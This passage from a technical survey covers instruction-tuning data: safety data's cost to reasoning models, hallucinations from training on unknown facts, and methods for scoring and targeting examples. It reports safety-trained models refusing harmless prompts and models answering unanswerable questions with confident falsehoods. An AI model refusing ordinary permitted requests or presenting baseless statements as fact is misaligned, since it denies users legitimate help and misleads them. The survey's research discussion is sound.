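*DataRx* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K mixed with different amounts of safety data. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples sharply reduced harmful responses, but adding more sometimes increased them again. The suggested cause is that a narrow set of examples teaches the model about a few specific risks and too little about the rest.

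### The cost to reasoning models

Safety training has worse side effects on models that have already learned long reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training made models less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored safety but lowered reasoning scores. Safety training can also make models refuse harmless prompts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a 7B reasoning model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts before safety training, and 41.2% and 36.4% after two methods designed for reasoning models.

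The source of the safety examples seems to strongly affect how much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had two small reasoning models of similar size, Qwen3 1.7B and a distilled DeepSeek model, write safety data for each other. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on the DeepSeek model's data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes such losses to a mismatch between the safety data and the model's own way of writing. It has the model rewrite each safety example before training, and discards rewrites that never finish or that comment on the rewriting task.

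That explanation fits the earlier results on conflicting answer formats, but it is incomplete, because in the ThinkSafe experiments even self-written safety data lowered the reasoning score of the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B. However, *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a minimal amount of safety data containing reasoning restored refusals and preserved reasoning ability.

### Facts the model doesn't know

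A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on answers containing facts it never learned encourages hallucinations, because the model has to produce statements it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

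They used short questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four random example questions with answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer (from always taking the most probable next token) and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

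| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is always correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The top answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% |

The first three categories count as known. The team kept the training set the same size and varied the share of unknown facts, then tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on.

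The model's accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples barely changed accuracy. Accuracy then fell as the model memorized the unknown examples. By 50 epochs the model had learned every training example, and the drop in accuracy was larger when the training set contained more unknown facts.

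Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear fit over all epochs and mixes:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, the fit predicts that learning all of that half lowers accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5 \approx 4.2$ points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

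In the extreme case, the model lost facts it used to have. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the original model had always answered correctly, was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the best epoch. With the natural mix, in which 36% of the facts were unknown, accuracy on the same questions fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%. The effect is modest unless unknown facts dominate the data or training runs very long.

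### Newer models and the cause of the errors

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same sequence in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The 1.5B Qwen model's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Its accuracy didn't fall when the data contained no unknown facts.

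The loss was smaller on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the same model's accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started.

The two teams explain the errors differently. Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model unknown facts of one kind, such as locations, also hurt its answers about other kinds, such as founders. They concluded that the model learns a habit of answering without any basis. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models invented facts about made-up subjects, which had either names that resembled real ones or random identifiers. The realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, while the random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts.

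A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, so the result favours interference between similar items in the model's memory as the explanation. The result also fits the idea that features with overlapping directions disturb each other. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model could learn to guess only when a question looks ordinary.

This may conflict with the advice to repeat long-reasoning data, since 16 passes is well beyond the point at which Gekhman and colleagues' models did best. Mathematical solutions contain few new facts about the world, which may limit the harm. After eight passes over long mathematical reasoning, Ren and colleagues' 14B model truthfully answered 98.2% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, up from 80.1%. The model's score for spotting false statements in supplied text also rose, from 54.7% to 72.8%. Neither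 test measures recall of obscure facts, where the damage would be most likely.

### Remedies in the data and what they cost

Removing unknown facts from the training set, or stopping training early, prevented most of the damage in the 2024 experiments. Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". With half the training set relabelled this way, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% after ordinary training. Whether this is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

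Long answers are harder to clean because one response can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, broke each response in a set of 3,468 conversations into separate claims. They asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, several questions about each claim. A stronger model then rewrote the response without the claims the base model couldn't reliably recall. About 79% of the factual claims survived. If too little remained, the rewritten response was a refusal.

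They then asked the fine-tuned models for short biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% with the original data to 56.2% with the rewritten data. But the model trained on the rewritten data declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 for the model trained on the original data. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported claims fell much more, from about 9,000 to 2,000.

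Other abilities declined little. The GSM8K score fell from 83.6 to 81.3, which may be noise. The IFEval score fell from 57.5 to 54.3 because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

A follow-up experiment varied only the share of known facts among the factual claims in the training responses. Each version had the same 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals.

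| Known share of factual claims | Biographies refused | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 of 500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 of 500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 of 500 | 39.1% |

Raising the share of known facts from zero to half made almost no difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured a steady decline. The refusals in the data may explain why. When the ordinary responses contain only known facts, the data consistently pair known facts with answers and unknown facts with refusals. Unknown facts in the ordinary responses make that pattern less consistent. If this explanation is right, a developer who removes half of the unknown claims may gain very little, though Becker and colleagues tested only one small model.

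RL that rewards correct final answers has a similar problem, because a refusal earns no reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that such training made models answer mathematics problems that have no answer. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable taught the models to recognise these with little loss of accuracy, but a 50% share could lower scores on ordinary problems. RL doesn't always have this effect. When Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 45.7% before RL to 51.8% after it, and refusals rose from 200 to 229.

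## Scoring and filtering individual examples

Developers can usually download or generate far more examples than they can practically train on. These examples are the *candidate pool*, and the number a developer may choose from it is the *selection budget*. When a developer has no particular task in mind, the usual approach is to score every example in the pool and keep the highest-scoring ones.

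### Scores from another model

Alpaca, a general instruction set, has 52,002 examples. An older OpenAI model wrote the responses, and many are wrong or irrelevant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models on either the filtered set or the full set, for the same number of epochs.

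GPT-4 rated the filtered model's answers higher on all four sets of test prompts, although that model had received less than a fifth of the updates. Three people also compared 160 pairs of answers from the 13B models. They preferred the filtered model in 63 cases and the full-data model in 33, with 64 ties. A model trained on about 9,000 random Alpaca examples did worse than the filtered one.

The differences were much smaller on benchmarks with fixed answers. The 7B model scored 12.20 on HumanEval with the filtered data and 11.59 with the random subset, a difference of one problem. On MMLU, it scored 38.78 with the filtered data, 36.93 with the random subset and 40.86 with the full set, so some of the discarded examples helped with knowledge questions.

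The filter also reduced the share of coding examples. The researchers found 718 of them in Alpaca by searching for the names of programming languages. The filter kept 85, or 12%, compared with 18% of the whole set, and the model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage on coding prompts. A filter that scores examples one at a time doesn't keep the domains in proportion, so a developer who filters mixed data should check each domain's share afterwards.

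### Instruction-following difficulty

ChatGPT's rating of an example is the same whichever model will train on it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed a score that depends on the model. They compute the SFT loss on a response $A$, averaged over its tokens, once with the instruction $Q$ in front of it, $s(A \mid Q)$, and once without, $s(A)$. The *instruction-following difficulty* (IFD) is the ratio of the two:

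$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

Suppose an instruction asks the model to correct the spelling in a sentence. Without the instruction, the model might give a typical token of the corrected sentence a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9. Given the instruction and the misspelled sentence, the probability might rise to 60%, for a loss of 0.5, so the IFD is about 0.5/3.9 = 0.13. If the instruction instead asks for a story about a dragon, the probability of a typical token might rise only from 10% to 13%, and the IFD is about 0.89.

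The method keeps examples with high scores, on the theory that the model still has something to learn from them. It discards examples that score above 1, because an instruction that makes its own response less likely is probably mismatched with it. In Alpaca, the top 5% were mostly requests to write stories, make lists or explain concepts, while the bottom 5% were mostly requests to rewrite or edit a sentence.

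LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the same model trained on all of it, with 49 wins, 26 losses and 25 ties in a human comparison. On WizardLM, a set of more complex instructions, the top 10% won 37 comparisons and lost 31, which is close to even. Random subsets of Alpaca did worse than the full set, and low-IFD subsets did worst of all. As with ChatGPT's ratings, the improvement in judged answers came with lower MMLU scores, which fell from 41.73 to 36.51 on Alpaca and from 37.75 to 33.08 on WizardLM.

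Papers define IFD in different ways. Some use a ratio of losses, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a ratio of perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the second ratio equals $e^{s(A \mid Q) - s(A)}$ and depends on the difference between the losses. If adding the question lowers an answer's loss from 4.0 to 3.0, the loss ratio is 0.75 and the perplexity ratio is 0.37. If it lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.5, the ratios are 0.50 and 0.61. The two definitions rank these examples in opposite orders, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

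### Complexity, quality and diversity

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built DEITA, a method that selects examples by complexity, quality and diversity. ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time, so they had it rewrite each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making them steadily more complex, and then rank the six versions side by side. They trained a LLaMA 7B model on these rankings to score the complexity of any instruction. They built a quality scorer by applying the same procedure to responses. For diversity, they added an example only if its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) was far enough from those of the examples already chosen.

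They tested each criterion separately by selecting 6,000 examples to fine-tune LLaMA 13B. One pool had about 300,000 fairly good examples, and the other had 100,000 weaker ones, including Alpaca. The scores are on MT-Bench:

| Selection rule | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Complexity scorer | 6.27 | 5.57 |
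| Quality scorer | 6.19 | 5.67 |

On the weaker pool, IFD did far worse than random selection. Choosing the responses with the highest perplexity did even worse, at 1.89, because they were typically very short, and IFD may have failed for a similar reason. The trained quality scorer barely beat selecting by response length, which takes almost no computation.

The evidence for selecting for diversity is weaker. On the weaker pool, it raised the score from 4.34 with random selection to 4.68. But random selection from the same pool scored 4.93 in the other comparisons, so the baseline varied between comparisons by more than the gain. Mistral 7B, trained on 6,000 examples selected using all three criteria, scored 7.22, about level with models trained on more than ten times as many.

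### Long responses and random samples

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, selected examples by length alone, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. Llama 2 7B trained on these beat versions trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples ChatGPT had rated highest, and on LIMA's hand-curated set. With GPT-4 as judge, it won 46.3% of comparisons against the LIMA-trained model and lost 28.3%. ChatGPT had rated most of the longest examples only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have discarded them.

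Judges often favour long answers, which could explain the result. The researchers point out that their model and the LIMA model wrote answers of similar length, so length can't account for that win. It could still account for part of the win over the model trained on the ChatGPT-rated set, which wrote shorter answers. The researchers' model also won 71.0% of 425 human judgments against a model trained on all of Alpaca, with the judges asked to ignore length.

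The advantage of long responses doesn't hold for every data pool. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected 70,000 examples from a pool of 2 million and averaged scores over four benchmarks and five runs. Random selection scored 82.58, close to the full pool's 83.25, but selecting the longest examples scored only 74.24. The training software cut examples off at 2,048 tokens, so many of the longest responses probably lost their endings, and the model may have learned not to finish its answers.

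Random selection is a stronger baseline than the early papers suggested. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested published methods by using each to select 10,000 examples from a large and varied pool. None consistently beat the random average by more than one point, and no method's advantage was statistically significant. With only five random runs, the test could easily have missed a small gain. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), random selection beat all but two of the methods tested, and the best method used examples of the target task to select data.

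Pool size probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier papers. A small pool like Alpaca has many bad examples, so a score that finds them is useful. A random sample from a large, already cleaned pool is good and varied, so scoring has less room to improve on it. The top-ranked examples may also lack variety, since most of them can have the same kind of prompt.

### What newer methods add

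*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt by how much the model's answers to it differ. The model answers each prompt five times with high randomness. The score is higher when the answers' embeddings are far apart and spread in several directions. The method then selects the highest-scoring prompts from each of 1,000 clusters to keep the selection varied.

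One study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 examples selected from each of three pools, averaging results over five runs. Its selection method beat random selection in all six combinations of model and pool, by 2.3 to 6.5 points on an average of reasoning, knowledge and coding tests. IFD beat random selection in five combinations, and a version of IFD computed by a small model beat it in all six. SelectIT, another published method, scored below random selection in all six.

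But the new method's lead depends heavily on its settings. With Llama 3 and a pool of GPT-4 answers to Alpaca prompts, it scored 50.85 and random selection scored 46.06. Its score fell to 46.23 with 500 clusters instead of 1,000, and to 45.91 with 2,000. It scored below 44 when it used only the distance between answers or only the number of directions. The settings that worked best here also did best on the other pools, which is some evidence that they generalise. But a developer with different data would have to search for the best settings again.

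The answer-divergence comparison leaves out the models' scores before fine-tuning. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*, include them. They fine-tuned three chat models on 30% of the GSM8K training set, chosen in different ways. These are GSM8K scores:

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.67 | 79.08 | 72.10 |
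| Full training set | 58.61 | 75.36 | 64.67 |
| Random 30% | 50.80 | 75.28 | 61.49 |
| Highest IFD | 52.08 | 77.33 | 60.02 |
| Longest responses | 51.25 | 78.70 | 60.65 |
| AlpaGasus rating | 52.77 | 76.57 | 60.88 |
| DEITA | 52.01 | 76.27 | 62.70 |
| Learned combination of scores | 55.42 | 79.00 | 65.96 |

The learned combination, which tunes its weights on a small set of validation problems, did best among the selections. But fine-tuning made Qwen and Llama worse at GSM8K whichever examples were chosen, so the best choice for those two models was not to fine-tune on this data. When a paper on data selection doesn't report the original model's score, readers can't tell whether fine-tuning made that model worse too.

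### A thousand experiments on reasoning data

All of these scores concern general instructions or short solutions. The largest study of long chains of thought is *OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026). In each of more than 1,000 experiments, the researchers built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the scores on eight mathematics, code and science benchmarks. They kept the best option at each step of the recipe before testing the next step.

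| Step | Better option | Worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Code-golf puzzles from StackExchange: 38.8 | Weakest of 27 sources: 21.6 |
| Number of code sources | Best two: 41.3 | Best sixteen: 36.4 |
| Filter for mathematics questions | Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini: 41.9 | Suitability rated by a model: 36.3 |
| Filter for mathematics answers | Random half: 41.6 | Answers that GPT verified: 40.0 |
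| Teacher for code answers | QwQ-32B: 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1: 42.3 |

The source of the questions made the biggest difference by far, up to 17 points. Mixing in more sources to increase variety lowered scores, because each extra source was weaker than the ones before it. Filtering questions instead of choosing them at random added about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code. The best filter for code kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. In mathematics and science, keeping the questions that a model answered at greatest length worked better.

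Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting new questions, and sometimes better, so a dataset can be enlarged without writing or finding more questions. Students learned more from QwQ-32B's answers than from DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA and 9 points higher on a programming benchmark. None of the answer filters did better than training on every answer.

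The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, and the 7B model trained on it averaged 55.3 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. The team fixed each choice before testing the next, so it couldn't find options that work only in combination. It also used eight of the twelve benchmarks to make those choices, but the final model still had the highest score in the comparison on three of the four held-out benchmarks. On the fourth, the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard test covering many subjects), it scored 10.2, while the model it started from scored 12.7.

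### Mathematics and code want different examples

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report from the Chinese company ZTE, tests whether one score suits every domain. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base to answer without long reasoning. They scored each example on length, loss, IFD and entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the response's tokens. For each domain, they trained on the 100,000 examples at the top or bottom of one ranking. These are changes in points relative to Qwen's own post-trained 8B model:

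| Examples chosen | Mathematics pool: AIME 2024 | Code pool: LiveCodeBench | Code pool: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | +9.58 | +0.30 | +3.33 |
| Highest entropy | +5.83 | −0.90 | +1.66 |
| Highest IFD | +3.75 | −5.98 | −2.92 |
| Lowest entropy | +2.50 | +1.50 | −7.09 |
| Lowest IFD | +1.66 | +0.90 | −5.00 |

Surprising, loosely specified examples (high IFD) worked better for mathematics, while predictable examples that follow closely from their instructions (low IFD) worked better for code. The ZTE team suggests that high-IFD examples force the model to work out the reasoning itself, while low-IFD examples give it clean practice in producing an exact format. They attribute the conflict to the limited capacity of an 8B model and did not test larger models.

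Models trained on data selected for one domain did worse in the other. The model trained on the best mathematics selection scored 42.50 on AIME 2024 and 20.36 on LiveCodeBench, while the model trained on the best code selection scored 28.33 and 25.15. This comparison overstates the effect of choosing examples, because one model trained only on mathematics and the other only on code. The single-score results within each pool are better evidence of that effect.

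Even there, the code results are close to the noise. Every LiveCodeBench score is a multiple of about 0.3, which suggests 334 graded answers. If so, the gap between 20.36 and 25.15 is 16 answers, or about one and a half standard errors. High-IFD examples lowered the code score by 20 answers, which is the strongest sign of a real conflict.

Length mattered more than IFD in mathematics. Removing length from the combination of all four scores lowered performance on AIME 2024 by 5.0 points, while removing IFD lowered it by only 0.4, though it also lowered IFEval by 2.0. In separate runs on long chains of thought, training on the 75,000 longest mathematics examples gave an average of 46.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for the 75,000 hardest. This agrees with the OpenThoughts result on filtering questions by answer length.

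The ZTE team also tried subtracting the two losses instead of dividing them. Selecting examples with the largest differences raised the AIME 2025 score by only 2.5 points, compared with 12.1 for the highest ratios, and the team concluded that division is better. But the instruction helps a lot on examples with a large difference, and selecting high ratios excludes roughly those examples, so the experiment mostly compared opposite ends of the ranking.

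### The conflict over correct answers

The ZTE team selected 100,000 examples by IFD and length, then found that 7,106 of them had responses that failed answer verification. Removing these examples raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 22.08 to 29.17, on AIME 2024 by 3.75 points, on IFEval by 2.21 and on LiveCodeBench by 1.20. The team concludes that correctness matters more than any sampling strategy.

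This conflicts with Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions trained a model about as well as correct ones. They sorted Qwen3 8B's long mathematics solutions by whether the final answer was right, then trained Olmo 3 7B on each group for 6,400 updates. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 29.3 on GPQA, while the model trained on correct solutions scored 37.3 and 23.4. Wrong solutions did better in seven of nine comparisons across three training schedules and three benchmarks. Guha and colleagues' verification filter also did worse than random choice, which is consistent with this finding.

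Noise could account for part of the conflict. The ZTE gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 differ by a factor of two, although the exams are similar, and the MATH-500 score fell slightly after filtering. The ZTE report gives one result before filtering and one after, with no repeated training runs. A gain of 7 points on a 30-question exam is probably too large to come only from randomness in sampling answers, but several of those points could come from random variation in training.

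Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions trained the model so well because they tended to come from harder problems, where a teacher makes more mistakes. A verification filter removes hard questions along with wrong answers. Since harder questions were useful in the OpenThoughts experiments, losing them could cancel the benefit of correct answers. Comparing a model trained on right solutions with one trained on wrong solutions to the same questions would separate the effects of correctness and difficulty, but none of these studies did that.

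The kind of response probably matters too. Even if its final answer is wrong, a long chain of thought can still teach a model to plan, check its work and finish. The ZTE examples had no long reasoning, so a mistake took up more of each response and there were fewer good steps to learn from.

The ZTE filter also cleaned an unusual set, because the examples had already been selected for high IFD. An example has a high IFD when the instruction does little to help predict the response, which is likely when the response answers the wrong question. Selecting by IFD may therefore have gathered mismatched pairs that were much worse than ordinary wrong solutions, even with the cutoff at 1. If so, a correctness check helps most right after a selection rule that favours difficult examples, and would help less on a random sample.

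## Selecting examples for a chosen target ability

A developer may want to improve one ability, such as answering medical questions, but have only ten or twenty examples that show it, along with several hundred thousand general ones. Targeted selection ranks the general examples by how much each should help the model on those few *target examples*. The scores in the previous section don't take a target ability into account.

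Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write the goal as finding, in a pool $D$, the subset $S$ of $B$ examples that gives the lowest expected loss on the target task $T$:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = B} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim T}\left[\ell(\theta_S; z)\right]$$

Here $B$ is the selection budget, $\theta_S$ is the model's weights after training on $S$, and $\ell(\theta_S; z)$ is the loss on a new example $z$ of the task. The developer doesn't have the new examples, so they estimate the expectation with the average loss on the target examples. An exact answer would still take a training run for every possible subset, and the number of ways to choose 10,000 examples from 200,000 has more than 17,000 digits. Practical methods instead represent each example as a list of numbers, measure how similar each candidate is to each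 target example, and apply a rule that uses those similarities to pick $B$ candidates.

### Comparing gradients with LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, built their method on the gradient dot-product rule, under which a step on one example lowers the loss on another when their gradients point the same way. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, using LoRA, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
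2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate and every target example for the LoRA weights only. Llama 2 7B has 135 million of these, under 2% of the model's size. Convert each candidate's gradient into the update that the optimizer Adam would make.
3. Multiply each result by a fixed matrix of random +1 and −1 entries, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers.
4. Score each candidate by the cosine similarity between its update and the target gradient, combined over the four checkpoints.
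5. Train the final model on the highest-scoring 5% of the pool.

For a candidate $z$ and a target example $q$, the score is

$$\text{Score}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\left(\nabla \ell(q; \theta_i),\; \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$, $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch, and $\Gamma$ is the Adam update. When a target has subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, the method averages the target gradients within each subtask and keeps the candidate's highest score for any of them.

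Gradients change during training, so the method uses a warm-up run to estimate them before the developer has chosen the training data. Data chosen with gradients from the base model, without a warm-up, gave an average score of 46.2 over three tests, against 46.0 for random data and 49.3 with the warm-up. The random projection works because it roughly preserves the angles between gradients. The method uses cosine similarity because short responses have larger gradients, so the plain dot product favoured short examples and gave markedly worse models.

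Xia and colleagues chose fine-tuning data from about 270,000 general examples. TyDiQA tests question answering in nine languages, and BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B: MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Mistral 7B: MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.6 | 46.4 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
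| LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in every column, by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Training on the full pool beat LESS on two of the three tests for Llama, and Mistral did best on MMLU with no fine-tuning. Training on only a small selection lowers scores more when the pool contains a lot of relevant data. On GSM8K, LESS scored 21.0 and the full pool 30.5, because the pool contained many worked solutions like the ones in the test.

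One target example was a Bengali question with a passage to answer it from. A word-matching search and a search by hidden states both returned Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS returned the same kind of task in English, a question with a passage.

### Cheaper signals from inside the model

Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model for every candidate. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* recommends RDS+, which needs only a forward pass. RDS+ represents each example by a weighted average of the last layer's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. Later tokens get more weight because their states reflect more of the text. In an example of $L$ tokens, token $i$ has weight $i/(1 + 2 + \dots + L)$, so three tokens have weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. RDS+ again compares examples by cosine similarity.

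These details seem to matter. Xia and colleagues tried an older version that used only the last token's state, and it did worse than random selection on all three tests. When they chose 10,000 examples for each of seven targets from a pool of 200,000, Llama 2 7B averaged 46.4 with RDS+, 44.2 with LESS and 42.2 with a random sample balanced across sources. Expanding the pool to 5.8 million raised the RDS+ average to 50.5 and its GSM8K score from 20.9 to 33.9, but didn't help random selection, which stayed near 41.

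Selection can also do worse than random when the target examples come from a different benchmark. The researchers selected one dataset for all seven tests, using difficult chat prompts from another benchmark, Arena Hard, as target examples. With Llama 2 7B, this scored 50.4, nearly as high as the 50.9 from using examples from the tests themselves. With Llama 3.1 8B and a different pool, it scored 67.3, far below the 76.1 with examples from the tests and also below the 74.7 with random selection.

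Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, also avoid gradients. Their method, NAIT, records how the activations in each layer change between the first and last token of the target examples, and finds the main direction of that change. It then keeps the candidates whose activations lie furthest along it. They used it to choose 10% of a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 answers for Llama 2 7B, once for each of five targets:

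| Target examples | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.81 | 15.68 | 25.23 | 47.16 | 38.52 |
| GSM8K | 46.45 | 16.00 | 27.84 | 46.54 | 40.28 |
| Code | 47.51 | 15.53 | 28.49 | 44.19 | 39.72 |
| TyDiQA | 46.17 | 13.80 | 25.02 | 47.78 | 40.00 |
| BBH | 47.78 | 13.34 | 25.15 | 45.93 | 40.46 |
| None (random 10%) | 47.14 | 14.13 | 25.55 | 44.16 | 39.21 |

On every test, the best of the five targeted selections was the one aimed at that test. If the target made no difference, this would happen about once in 3,000 tries, so the table is good evidence that targeting has an effect. The gains over random selection are modest, though, ranging from 0.7 points on MMLU to 3.6 on TyDiQA. Data chosen for one ability also sometimes hurt another. For example, the TyDiQA and BBH selections lowered GSM8K scores.

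### From scores to a selection

Once every candidate has a score for every target, a developer still needs a rule for choosing. Take four candidates, a mathematics target and a code target:

| Candidate | Mathematics | Code | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LESS uses a highest-score rule, which ranks each candidate by its best score for any target and takes the top of the list. With a budget of two, it picks A and B and neglects code entirely. RDS+ uses turn-taking (also called round-robin), which goes through the targets one by one and takes the best remaining candidate for each. It picks A for mathematics and C for code.

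The highest-score rule fails here because the mathematics scores are larger overall, and the same thing happens with real data. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, used LESS to choose data for seven tests at once and found that the size of the influence scores differed greatly between tests. LESS chose the most examples for MMLU, which had the largest scores, but the model's performance on MMLU didn't improve. LESS averaged 44.4 with 10% of the pool and 45.2 with 15%, slightly below random selection at 44.9 and 45.7.

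Their remedy, BIDS, puts the scores on one scale by subtracting each target's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example above, that turns A's mathematics score into 0.98 and C's code score into 1.05, so even the highest-score rule would now pick A and C. BIDS then repeatedly adds the candidate whose score on some target most exceeds the current selection's average. It averaged 46.0 and 46.1 at the two budgets. At 15%, its entire advantage over random selection came from IFEval (22.6 against 18.8), and it scored lower than random selection on three of the other six tests.

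Neither turn-taking nor rescaling deals with duplicates. Two copies of one example get the same score, and a rule that scores candidates separately will take both. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, subtract a penalty for similarity to examples already chosen. If $\text{Rel}(x)$ is a candidate's total score over the target examples and $w(x, x')$ is its similarity to a chosen example $x'$, the method adds the candidate with the largest

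$$\text{Rel}(x) - 2\lambda \sum_{x' \in S} w(x, x')$$

Suppose the selection already includes A, and candidate B is nearly the same problem, with a score of 0.8 and a similarity to A of 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. Candidate E scores 0.7 and has a similarity to A of 1.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, B is worth $0.8 - 0.38 = 0.42$ and E is worth $0.7 - 0.22 = 0.48$, so the method takes E. The penalty matters most when the budget is tiny. With 1,350 of 270,000 examples, the method beat LESS and matched or beat training on the full pool for Mistral 7B. Some of that gain came from extra examples that the researchers generated to cover what the selection missed. The full pool is also easy to match for this model, since training on it in Xia and colleagues' experiment left Mistral worse at MMLU and BBH than before fine-tuning.

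### Separating the representation from the rule

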